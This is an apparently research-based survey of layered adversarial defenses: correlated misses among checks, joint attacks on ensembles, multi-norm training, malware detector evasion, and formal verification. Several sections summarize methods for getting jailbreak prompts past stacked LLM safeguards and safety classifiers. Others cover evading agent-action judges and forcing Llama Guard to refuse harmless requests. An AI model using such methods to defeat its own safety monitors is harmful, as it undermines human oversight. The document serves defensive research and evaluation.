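The nine pairs give the better estimate of the gradient attack's effect. Their AUC under that attack ranged from 0.06 to 0.35. In the other three pairs, the software that computed the verifier's gradients prepared images slightly differently from the verifier itself, which weakened the attack. In one of these three, the AUC fell only from 0.754 to 0.744, and the other two were no better than chance even before any attack.

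Attackers who see yes-or-no decisions appear to do worse than attackers with no access, but the difference is within the margin of error. The two rows also come from different methods, and an attacker who sees decisions could still use the method from the no-access row.

The verifiers were weak even on unattacked images, where they scored a right answer above a wrong one only about two-thirds of the time. Better verifiers seem harder to attack through queries. In the strongest pair, answers whose verdicts the attacker couldn't flip started 0.335 from the decision threshold on average, compared with 0.047 for those whose verdicts flipped.

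The attacker in these tests also knew which answers were right. That is realistic for someone who wants a particular wrong answer accepted, but less so for someone who wants to disrupt the whole system. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested attackers without this knowledge only against the answering model's own confidence. Those attackers lowered its AUC to between 0.26 and 0.46, whereas attackers who knew the right answers usually lowered it to near zero.

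### Independence depends on access

In both Leong's experiments and the vision-language study, a separate model helped when the attacker could optimize against only the first model. In the vision-language study, on images built to corrupt the answering model's confidence, that model's AUC fell to about 0.05, while the separate verifier's stayed near 0.57.

Most of that benefit disappeared when the attacker had the second model's gradients. The vision-language result is stronger evidence because it comes from nine pairs of separately developed models with 200 questions each, while Leong's joint attack covers 13 eligible prompts and two versions of one model. Developing a verifier separately evidently doesn't protect it when its gradients are available. The numbers can't be compared, because an AUC measures how well the verifier ranks answers, while Leong counted prompts that got past both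 models.

An attacker may not need the gradients. After 600 queries that returned scores, the average verifier was already no better than chance, so a service that shows users its verifier's scores loses much of the protection. A service also can't keep the weights secret if it uses a public model. The ten safety classifiers that Young tested are publicly available, so an attacker who guesses which one a service uses can download it and compute its gradients.

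## Why do separate checks fail on the same input?

The usual argument for adding checks is that their miss rates multiply. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, both miss an attack 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. A third such check would lower this to 0.1%. Engineers call this defense in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that very high safety usually requires it, because no single technique is reliable enough. But as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, people recommend layers without working out how much protection each one adds, and miss rates multiply only if the layers fail independently.

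### When misses are correlated

If two checks have the same miss rate p, the share of inputs that both miss is

p² + φ · p(1 − p)

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checks always miss the same inputs. If each check misses p = 10% of inputs and φ = 0.4, both miss 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6% of inputs. The second check still catches more than half of the attacks the first one misses, but 4.6 times as many get through as would if the misses were independent.

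Two checks' misses can be correlated even if the checks have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each check misses 2% of easy attacks and 42% of hard ones, and a fifth of all attacks are hard. Each check then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both checks miss about 3.6% of attacks, which gives a correlation (φ) of 0.28.

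The 1% and 4.6% figures are averages over a fixed collection of inputs, so neither limits an attacker who searches for inputs that both checks miss. If only one in a billion permitted changes to an image gets past both checks, random attempts will almost never find it, but a gradient search might find it every time. Two checks may also share many mistakes on a test set yet have no common weakness that the attacker can exploit with the permitted changes.

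Repeated attempts also help the attacker, as they do against randomized ensembles. Even if misses are independent, 100 unrelated attempts with a 1% chance of success each give a 63% chance of at least one success.

### The cost of fooling two models at once

Linear models show how much harder it can be to fool two classifiers at once than to fool one. Suppose two linear classifiers both label an input correctly, and the input is the same distance m, the margin, from each decision boundary. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the directions that lower each classifier's score fastest.

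Fooling either classifier alone takes a change of length m. To fool both, the attacker does best to move halfway between the two directions. Their sum has length √(2 + 2c) and moves the input 1 + c toward each boundary. Scaling the sum so that it moves the input exactly m toward each boundary gives the smallest L2 change that fools both:

m · √(2 / (1 + c))

| Cosine between gradients | Change needed to fool both |
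|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 1.00 m |
| 0.5 | 1.15 m |
| 0 (right angles) | 1.41 m |
| −0.5 | 2.00 m |
| −1 (opposite directions) | impossible |

When the gradients are at right angles, the attacker therefore needs a change only 41% larger to fool both classifiers than to fool one. In the earlier example of two classifiers with scores of 0.9 − a and 0.9 − b, fooling both takes a change of 0.9 × 1.41 = 1.27, which is why an attacker with a budget of 1 could fool either one but not both.

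Gradients at right angles seem to be the realistic case. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared the gradients of several ImageNet networks and found cosines close to 0. If the linear formula held for such networks, adding a second network would protect only images whose margin is between 71% and 100% of the attacker's budget. The white-box attacks on ordinary ensembles showed that ordinary networks have much smaller margins. Adversarial training is more useful because it increases the margin m.

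### More models, other budgets and curved boundaries

With k classifiers whose gradients are all at right angles, the attacker needs a change of m√k, or 2.83m for eight classifiers. If every pair of gradients has a cosine of c, the cost is

m · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

Even moderate similarity limits how much extra models help. At c = 0.5, fooling eight classifiers takes a perturbation of size 1.33m, and adding more classifiers can never raise that above 1.41m.

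The 41% figure also applies only to L2 budgets. An L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. If two classifiers use no pixels in common, their gradients are at right angles, but the attacker can change both sets of pixels by the full amount, so fooling the second classifier doesn't require a larger budget. If both classifiers give every pixel equal weight but disagree about the harmful direction for half of them, only the other half is useful for fooling both, and the attacker needs twice the budget.

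The boundaries in deep networks curve, so the formula holds only near the input, and the attacker may find a point farther away where the boundaries are closer together. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* proves that PGD can find a near-optimal joint attack on linear two-class models whenever some permitted change fools them all. The attack uses a loss that drops to zero for each classifier that is wrong, so each step targets only the classifiers that are still correct.

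There is no such proof for deep networks, but the attack worked well on them. Perdomo and Singer, who developed it, tested five ImageNet networks with different architectures on 100 images that all five labeled correctly. The best of five single-network attacks, chosen separately for each image, fooled all five networks on only 1% of the images. Attacking the average of the networks' scores fooled all five on 45%, and PGD on the new loss did so on 64%. A tester who measured only transfer would have concluded that these networks almost never fail together.

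Those attacks could cause any wrong label, so a rule requiring unanimous agreement would have rejected some of the 64%. An attacker who expects such a rule can aim for the wrong label that is easiest to produce across the whole group.

### Where shared weaknesses come from

One reason is that the checks were trained on similar data. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) proves that when linear classifiers or certain small neural networks are trained on similar data, similar changes to an input can often fool them. One simple attack doesn't need a model. The attacker shifts the input in the direction that runs from the average example of its own class to the average example of another.

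In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how much two models' weaknesses overlap. They first showed that an attacker usually has many successful directions. Against a linear model, a budget of three times the margin allows up to nine such directions at right angles to one another, and this maximum grows with the square of the budget. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives a construction with a similar tradeoff for L∞ budgets.

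On handwritten digits, one fully connected network could be fooled by moving an image in any of 44 directions on average, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, only about two of 15 directions transferred. The networks' decision boundaries were also close together. An attack had to move an image an average distance of 1.64 to fool one network, and along that direction the two networks' boundaries were only 0.32 apart. The gap was 0.63 when the second network had been through an early form of adversarial training.

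Similar architectures can lead to similar internal representations. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies simplified models that represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. If the feature arrangements of two such models differ only by a rotation, exactly the same input changes work best against both. The rotation can make the models' weights look unrelated, so comparing the weights might not reveal the shared vulnerability.

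Different models don't always share a weakness, though. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues also built a modified digit dataset on which attacks failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models, even though attackers could fool each kind directly.

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, can make otherwise different models more alike. Many developers now distill from the same few leading models, so their products may inherit the same weaknesses.

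### How many inputs does it take to defeat a pool of models?

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a way to measure this. Their score for a pool of M models is

SAR = k / M

where k is the smallest number of distinct inputs, each within the attack budget, that together defeat a chosen share of the models. If one input defeats all 20 models in a pool, the score is 0.05. If every model needs its own input, it is 1. The score is also 1 if no set of permitted inputs can defeat enough models.

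The estimate of k comes from running a joint attack on the whole pool, removing the models the attack defeats, and repeating the process on the rest. A better attack might need fewer inputs, so the estimate is an upper limit on the true value of k.

The first test used three pools of 20 classifiers trained to recognize digits. The networks in the least diverse pool differed only in their random starting weights. The next pool also varied the training data and settings, and the most diverse pool varied the architecture as well. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, the most diverse pool had a much higher SAR than the others, and it kept an advantage at larger budgets. Diversity may not be the only reason, because the most diverse pool also contained convolutional networks, which may be harder to fool individually.

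The distillation experiment avoids this problem by following the same networks over time. The team trained the 20 diverse networks further on 240,000 digit images labeled by a single teacher. The number of inputs needed to defeat 85% of the pool fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual networks barely changed.

They then fine-tuned two pools of language models, first on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and later on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker added a short piece of text to each of 100 harmful requests. The table shows the average number of different additions needed to make every model in a pool comply.

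| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Fine-tuning may have caused part of the decline by weakening the models' refusals in general. Results from a third pool, of ten small models, suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. After fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, their SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, while their average individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. The attack generated its additions with a language model and extended them with a gradient-free search, so a white-box gradient attack might need fewer inputs.

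SAR describes the risk to many separate services better than the risk to one system with several checks. An attacker who needs two inputs to defeat six services can send both, but a system that requires six models to agree fails only if a single input defeats all of them.

### Seven safeguards around one language model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an openly available language model: a separate guard model that classifies prompts and responses, two filters on the prompt's text, two probes of Vicuna's internal activations, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and an aggregator that answers several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. The attacker knew the safeguards and tested 100 harmful requests, using a genetic search that recombines sentences and keeps the most successful prompts.

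Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that earlier work often confused:

- Can an attacker get the same *request* past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each?
- Do two safeguards miss the same *prompt*?
- How often does an attack on the complete system succeed?

The formula with φ applies only to misses on the same prompt. Different prompts making the same request might each get past a different safeguard, even though no single prompt gets past them all.

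For requests, the correlation between safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair was clearly above 0.62, the average correlation between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard, so these figures alone don't show that the safeguards share a large weakness. Much of the correlation came from the requests themselves, because some were easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded against unprotected Vicuna, the average correlation fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the same adjustment lowered it by only 34%.

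For prompts, one text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 test prompts. Four of the seven safeguards returned Vicuna's own response to at least 770 of them. Their thresholds let through 99% of ordinary instructions and nearly all of the attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in such comparisons to reveal checks that do almost nothing.

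The table compares how often attacks succeed against the complete system with the rate the separate tests would predict, which is the share of requests that beat every safeguard when each is tested individually.

| System | Predicted | Measured | Strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Adding five weaker safeguards to the strongest of the six lowered the attack success rate by about seven percentage points, less than half the predicted drop. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance probably explains part of it. The prediction counts a request as blocked if any of six separate attacks on it fails, and because the search is random, an attack can fail by chance. For example, separate attacks beat both text filters on 65% of requests, but an attack on the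 two together succeeded on 72%, the same rate as against the stronger filter alone.

The complete system was also much less useful. It refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, whereas 60% were refused by at least one safeguard when the safeguards were tested separately.

These results depend heavily on the attack. When a language model rewrote the requests instead, the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.33. The guard model missed 19% of these attacks and 3% of the genetic ones, even though the rewriting attack tried about a thirtieth as many prompts.

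### Rules and language models make different mistakes

Six of those seven safeguards barely reduced the success of the genetic attack, so they provide little evidence about combining checks that work. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested stronger checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One check is a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text, and the other four are language models acting as judges. The table shows results for 560 actions that the checks should have stopped.

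| Pair | Missed by each | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge missed about as many actions together as they would if their errors were independent. The two judges missed almost five times as many together as independent errors would produce, which corresponds to a correlation (φ) of about 0.43.

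Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers. If a referral to a human counts as a miss, two judges equal 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge equal 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different developers made little difference. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule check's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. A check's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to a system.

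The low correlation doesn't prove that rules and judges are independent, and Yang's formal test for independence was inconclusive. On commands collected by another team, where every check missed most cases, pairs of checks that included rules were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Rules can also be independent without being very effective. They missed 53% of actions in areas they had not been written for.

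In these tests, no attacker adapted to the checks. An attacker who knows the 174 patterns can write an action that matches none of them, and then only has to fool the judge.

### Where diversity helps

Diversity clearly helps against attacks that don't target every check. *Unity is strength* (2021) combined three detectors that examine a network's internal activations in different ways, because each caught some attacked images that the others missed. DVERGE also made large gains against transferred attacks, but those gains mostly disappeared under white-box PGD, and *Unity is strength* left adaptive attacks for future work.

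He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested adaptive attacks on combined checks. One target was Feature Squeezing, which compares the classifier's predictions for the original image, a copy with fewer colors and a smoothed copy. Its developers chose these alterations to complement each other, since reducing colors removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. On CIFAR-10, an attack needed an average L2 change of 0.214 to fool the classifier without a defense, 0.945 to fool it after color reduction, and 0.205 after smoothing. Evading the complete detector was not much harder than defeating color reduction alone. An attack could also evade a combination of three independently designed detectors with little more distortion than the strongest one required.

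The linear model may explain why a weak check adds so little. If two boundaries at right angles are 0.945 and 0.205 away from the input, the shortest change that crosses both has length √(0.945² + 0.205²) = 0.967, only 2% more than the distance to the farther boundary.

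## Which routes open when the attacker changes the kind of attack?

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their pair verifier on L∞ attacks of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, it accepted 57.2% of the images on which such attacks had fooled the classifier, but 95.6% when the attacker had an L2 budget of 3.0 instead. The system then rejected only 4.4% of the attacked images, less than the 5.55% of ordinary images it rejects by mistake. The share accepted also rose on SVHN, from 56.9% to 94.5%, but fell on STL-10, from 51.3% to 37.6%.

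### What each norm allows

*RAMP* (2024), which presents a method for training against several norms, gives 0.5 as the standard L2 budget on CIFAR-10. An L2 budget limits only the overall length of the change, so an attacker could change a single color value by about 128 levels out of 255. An L∞ budget of 8/255 limits the change in each value to eight levels, but changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an L2 length of (8/255) × √3,072 = 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Each budget therefore permits changes that the other rules out, and training on one kind of attack may never expose a model to the other.

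In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained one network on L∞ attacks and another on L2 attacks, then tested both against twelve kinds of attack to measure how far the protection carries over. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, and the color attack shifts colors across the image. The last column gives *union accuracy*, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack.

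| CIFAR-10 network trained on | No attack | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Color | Spatial | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | 85.5% | 51.0% | 59.4% | 56.3% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| L2 attacks | 91.1% | 29.4% | 70.0% | 33.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

L∞ training clearly helps against L2 attacks at the standard budget of 0.5, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the pair verifier with a budget of 3.0, six times as large. On 32 × 32 images, that budget covers every change that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows, and an attacker who spread it evenly could change each value by almost 14 levels. The pair verifier's poor result of 95.6% therefore reflects a much larger attack as well as a different norm. A test with a budget of 0.5 would help to separate the two effects.

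Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't explain the STL-10 result, but the L2 attack may have been weaker than the L∞ attack because of the image size. STL-10 photographs are 96 × 96 pixels, or 27,648 color values. At that size, changing every value by eight levels gives an L2 length of 5.2, so an L2 budget of 3.0 no longer covers the whole L∞ set. Spread evenly, that budget allows a change of fewer than five levels per value.

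The paper doesn't give the image sizes, but the system took 1.4 milliseconds per STL-10 image and about 0.4 per CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, which suggests that the STL-10 images were larger. Other differences could also matter, such as the classifier's accuracy on clean images, which was 74% on STL-10, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on SVHN. Repeating the STL-10 test with a budget of 9.0 would allow the same average change per value as on CIFAR-10.

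### Training against several norms

Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave multi-norm training of the verifier to future work, so the evidence for it comes from single classifiers. In *RAMP*'s experiments, a network trained on L∞ attacks lost much of its L∞ robustness after one more pass through the data with L1 attacks. To counter this, *RAMP* trains on whichever attack gives the higher loss and penalizes differences between the network's predictions under the two attacks on images that the network already gets right.

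The best *RAMP* network on CIFAR-10 classified 54.7% of images correctly under L∞ attacks and 53.3% when the attacker could choose among L1, L2 and L∞. The choice of norm therefore lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. The attacks used standard perturbation budgets, and the network was very large and trained with extra data.

Smaller networks and larger budgets give worse results. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on correlations between weights to *RAMP*'s method, and tests a ResNet-18 with an L2 budget of 1.5, an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L1 budget of 12. Union accuracy was 37.5%, compared with 37.1% without the penalty. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 43.4% under L∞ attacks alone. With ordinary L∞ training, the same architecture reached 82.4% and 47.1%, so covering the extra norms lowered clean accuracy by about 7.5 points and L∞ robustness by about four.

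Dai and colleagues also included attacks that no norm describes well. A network trained only on L2 attacks had 1.2% union accuracy across L2, L∞, spatial and color attacks. Training on the worst of the four attacks for each image raised this to 37.4%, but took 61 hours instead of 9 and lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 84.3%.

Penalizing how far an L2 attack could move the network's class scores achieved most of the same gain with less training time. After 17 hours of training on only one of the four attacks, that network reached 31.3% accuracy across all four. Across all twelve attacks, though, the best network trained on a single attack with this type of penalty had only 8.4% union accuracy.

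A defender who trains against new attacks one at a time can also lose protection against earlier ones. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the L2-trained network on spatial attacks alone, its accuracy under L2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. When they used the penalty in both stages, it fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

### A specialist for each norm

A system can keep several specialists and choose between them instead of making one network handle every norm. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) built a network in which three layers each have four versions, called experts, one each for clean images, L1 attacks, L2 attacks and L∞ attacks. At each of these layers, a small router picks one expert for each input. Union accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, a little over two points higher than the best earlier method on each.

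The router gives the attacker a new target. Zhang and Wang designed an L∞ attack that steers the input to the L1 experts and fools them at the same time. Accuracy fell to 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on the ImageNet images. Both results are below the reported union accuracies, so the standard attacks used to measure union accuracy had missed successful L∞ attacks. The CIFAR-100 result is also below the 15.9% union accuracy of the best earlier method, although that method was not tested against an attack designed for it.

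Zhang and Wang limited the problem by excluding experts that were weak against any norm. When they relaxed this rule, accuracy on the ImageNet images rose from 42.0% to 47.5% under the standard L∞ attack but fell from 38.2% to 15.7% under the steering attack, so a developer who ran only the standard test would have chosen the less secure system.

### Changes that keep a program working

An attacker who hides malware can't change its bytes freely, because the program still has to run. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a detector that turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18. They used two attacks:

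- PGD changes the image by up to 8/255 per value. The attacker knows the detector's weights, but nothing in the attack ensures that the altered image corresponds to a working program.
- MalGuise edits the program itself. It redirects function calls through added code containing instructions that do nothing, then returns to the original path. A tree search chooses the edits using only the detector's score.

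They then trained versions of the detector on each attack. The table gives attack success rates on malware that all the detectors caught before the attack, averaged over five months of test data and three false-positive rates between 0.5% and 2%.

| Detector | PGD, 8/255 | MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Best version trained on PGD | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
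| Trained on MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. Training on PGD barely changed MalGuise's success rate, and the difference is well within the variation between months. Li and colleagues attribute this to PGD altering nearly every value slightly, while MalGuise alters a few parts of the file a lot. MalGuise was also weak against this detector to begin with. It succeeded over 90% of the time against a different malware detector, so the 5.1% success rate here may partly reflect a search that works poorly on this type of model.

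Li and colleagues suggest running both trained detectors and flagging a program if either one flags it, but they did not test this. A program would have to get past both detectors, so at unchanged thresholds each attack should succeed no more often than it does against the better detector alone. Success rates would then be at most about 12% for PGD and 5% for MalGuise, unless stronger versions of these attacks do better. However, two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless programs could together flag up to 2%. An attacker could also try to combine both kinds of change, and neither detector would have been trained on that combination.

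### Attacks that need no gradients

MalGuise works without gradients because edits to code are discrete. Attackers also use gradient-free searches when they don't have the weights or when the gradients are misleading. Researchers have tried such searches on only some of the checks:

| Check | Gradient-free search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yu's PGD-based detector | Blending an attacked image with the original, guided by the detector's tests | Almost every attack succeeded undetected |
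| AlignFix | Queries for scores or for decisions only | Described by its developers as highly effective |
| Vision-language verifier | 600 queries for scores | Verifier no better than chance |
| Seven safeguards around Vicuna | Genetic search over prompts | 2% of attacks succeeded |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test their verifier against a purely gradient-free attack. Even the attack that started from AutoAttack's outputs finished with PGD, which uses gradients. Gradient-based attacks clearly work against this verifier, so a gradient-free test matters less here than it would for a check that seems to stop nearly every attack.

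### Making the system reject good inputs

An attacker may want the system to refuse service rather than accept a wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) distinguishes two such attacks. One makes a classifier treat legitimate activity as malicious and block it, and the other uses up the system's resources.

Requiring unanimity makes forced rejection easier, because the attacker has to fool only one member and can pick the one with the smallest margin.

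Multi-Shield's results show how often an attacker could force the system to reject inputs, although its developers counted these rejections as successful defenses. When AutoAttack targeted only the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the classifier was always wrong, so the 91.8% of attacks that the system withstood must all have been rejections. An attacker who wanted rejections would therefore have succeeded 91.8% of the time without knowing that the system used CLIP.

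Detectors are usually scored with a measure like Tramèr's robust error, which counts a rejection as a mistake only if the input was unaltered, so needless rejections of attacked inputs don't affect the score. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* reports that adversarially trained models classify more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. A system that rejects inputs only when the answer is probably wrong could keep many of those correct answers.

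Forced rejection also works on text. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) used GCG to replace tokens in a harmful prompt and deleted the less important ones, favoring short results that no longer resembled the original. Adding about 30 characters of this text to ordinary requests made the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of them. Pixel changes likewise made Llama Guard 3 Vision flag harmless pictures.

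To block someone else's requests, the attacker has to get the text into them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit a software flaw or persuade people to use a malicious prompt template. The victim would then see only that the service keeps refusing ordinary questions.

### Making the check expensive

Some systems save money by calling an expensive model only when a cheap model's confidence is low, so an attacker can raise costs by triggering the expensive model. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) attacks chains of language models in which a decision module chooses whether to pass each question to a stronger model. Adding optimized text to the question raised the token cost by up to 148.9% and the running time by up to 108.9%. *RerouteGuard* (2026) studies routers that choose a model before any model answers. Attacks that push queries to the expensive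 model succeeded close to 90% of the time on two of the four routers tested.

These systems use the stronger model to answer questions, but cascaded safety checks have the same structure. In Anthropic's trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. An attacker who could make every conversation trigger the probe would use that classifier about 18 times as often as an ordinary user. This would cost the provider money without getting any harmful answer through.

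Yu's detector is also exposed, because the number of gradient steps it runs depends on the image. An image whose label is hard to change could use all 1,000 steps of the slowest test, unless the detector stops as soon as the count passes its threshold. A pair verifier gives the attacker less to exploit, since it runs each model once on every input. But researchers have built "sponge examples", which make even a single run take 10 to 200 times the resources of a regular input.

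## What would turn agreement into a guarantee?

A failed attack on an ensemble shows only that one search found no harmful input. Harmful inputs may still exist, and gradient masking is one reason a search can miss them. A certificate covers every input within the budget, including any that future attacks might find.

### How many joint errors does a gradient attack miss?

In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) measured the difference for pairs of networks. They trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits (MNIST) and ten to recognize clothing (Fashion-MNIST), each with one hidden layer of 30 units. For each dataset, they chose 200 images that all ten networks labeled correctly and six L∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.06. Ten networks form 45 pairs, so there were 45 × 200 × 6 = 54,000 cases per dataset. In each case, they looked for a change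 within the budget that makes both networks wrong.

They searched with a joint gradient attack and with Marabou, a formal verifier. The attack lowers both networks' scores for the right label and gives less weight to a network once it is wrong. Marabou combines the two networks into one larger network with a shared input and analyzes the whole set of permitted inputs. With enough time, it either returns an input that meets the stated conditions or proves that none exists.

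| Joint errors found | Best of three gradient attacks | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,574 | 16,826 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 22,129 | 33,152 |
| Total | 27,703 | 49,978 |

The gradient attack found 45% fewer joint errors than the verifier overall, and only a third as many on MNIST. A stronger attack would probably close part of the gap, since this one was fairly simple. But the verifier's total may also be too low, because to save time it checked only whether the second-ranked label could overtake the correct one. When it found no error, a third label might still have been able to win, so that result is not a full certificate.

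A joint error here means that both networks are wrong, possibly with different labels. A pair verifier would catch the cases where the labels differ.

Amir and colleagues used the results to choose ensemble members. They gave each network a *uniqueness score* of 100% minus the average share of images on which it had a joint error with another member. In one MNIST ensemble of five, the network with the lowest score at a budget of 0.02 was also the most accurate on clean images. Replacing it with an outside network made the ensemble more robust on 200 random test images and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

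The gradient attack made two MNIST ensembles look much more diverse than they were, and it understated the difference between them. It estimated their average uniqueness at 83% and 93%, while the verifier's figures were 55% and 77%.

Checking a pair of MNIST networks usually took a few seconds, and about 1% of these checks reached the two-hour limit. When Amir and colleagues ran the verifier on full ensembles of five, 35% of the MNIST checks were still unfinished after 24 hours. A system that requires unanimity may not need the larger check, because a full proof that no permitted input fools both members A and B also proves that none can fool all five.

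### What a reliable detector would imply

Tramèr's proof that letting a classifier reject inputs at most doubles the attack budget it can withstand resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect. Readers can test a detector's claims against the proof by subtracting its false-positive rate, the share of attacks it misses and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. This gives a cautious estimate of the share of images the system handles safely.

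For example, one 2021 detector for CIFAR-10 had a false-positive rate of up to 20% and missed up to 19% of adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4.0. Its classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images. If those figures were right, the system would handle at least 56% of images safely, and one could use it to build a very slow classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy at that budget. The detector may have been a major, unnoticed advance in robust classification, but more likely its developers tested it with a weak attack.

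The same detector's results on MNIST were even less plausible. The attacker's budget was 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so the attacker could often replace one digit with another.

A detector can pass this test and still fail completely. Two of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined passed, and one of them measures how class scores shift under noise. It passed because its claimed 66% at 8/255 was below the 79% that the best classifier reached at 4/255, but an adaptive attack had already evaded it every time.

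The proof doesn't settle whether rejection helps more against adversarial patches. It relies on a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't.

Tramèr's reverse construction shows how a check could give a guarantee. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every image within 4/255 of the original photograph. The attacker changes the photograph by up to 8/255, and the system accepts the altered image only if it can prove that the label stays the same within 4/255 of that image too. The midpoint between the two images is within 4/255 of both, so the classifier gives it the correct label and also the same label as the altered image. The accepted label is therefore correct.

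Requiring a proof before accepting a label would guarantee the label, at least for photographs on which the classifier is already robust. In Tramèr's comparison, a certified classifier from 2020 had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector from 2021 handled 37% of images safely at 8/255, so the option to reject added about four percentage points.

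### How a proof about a network works

The method that takes the least computation is to pass bounds through the network. The verifier starts with the range of values each pixel can take, works out the range of each unit in the first layer, and continues through the layers until it has a range for each label's score. If the right label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, the verifier certifies the image.

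These ranges are often too wide. Suppose one hidden unit can take values from 0.5 to 1.5 and another from 0.7 to 1.7. The classifier is right if the first minus the second, plus 0.5, is positive. The verifier treats the units as independent, so it has to allow for the worst combination, 0.5 − 1.7 + 0.5 = −0.7, and can't certify the image. But if the second unit is always 0.2 higher than the first, the true result is always 0.3 and the image is safe.

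Better methods track how units depend on the input and on one another. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) describes two common types. Linear programming replaces each unit's nonlinear behavior with linear limits. Semidefinite programming also limits the products of pairs of values, which usually gives tighter bounds but takes much longer.

Exact solvers avoid such approximations. The most common type of unit, a ReLU, passes on positive values and outputs zero otherwise. If the solver can't determine in advance whether a unit's input will be positive, it may have to check both cases, so n undecided units can create up to 2ⁿ combinations. Solvers can often rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the time still grows exponentially.

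All these methods are *sound*, meaning they never certify an image if a permitted change can alter its label. The approximate methods can fail to certify safe images, so the share they certify is a lower limit on the network's true robust accuracy. The share that survives PGD is an upper limit. Maleki and Adibi tested a two-layer MNIST network with a budget of 0.1. Linear programming certified 42% of images and PGD failed to change the label of 90%, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between those figures. Semidefinite programming certified 88%, which narrowed the range to two percentage points, but it took about five and a half hours per image.

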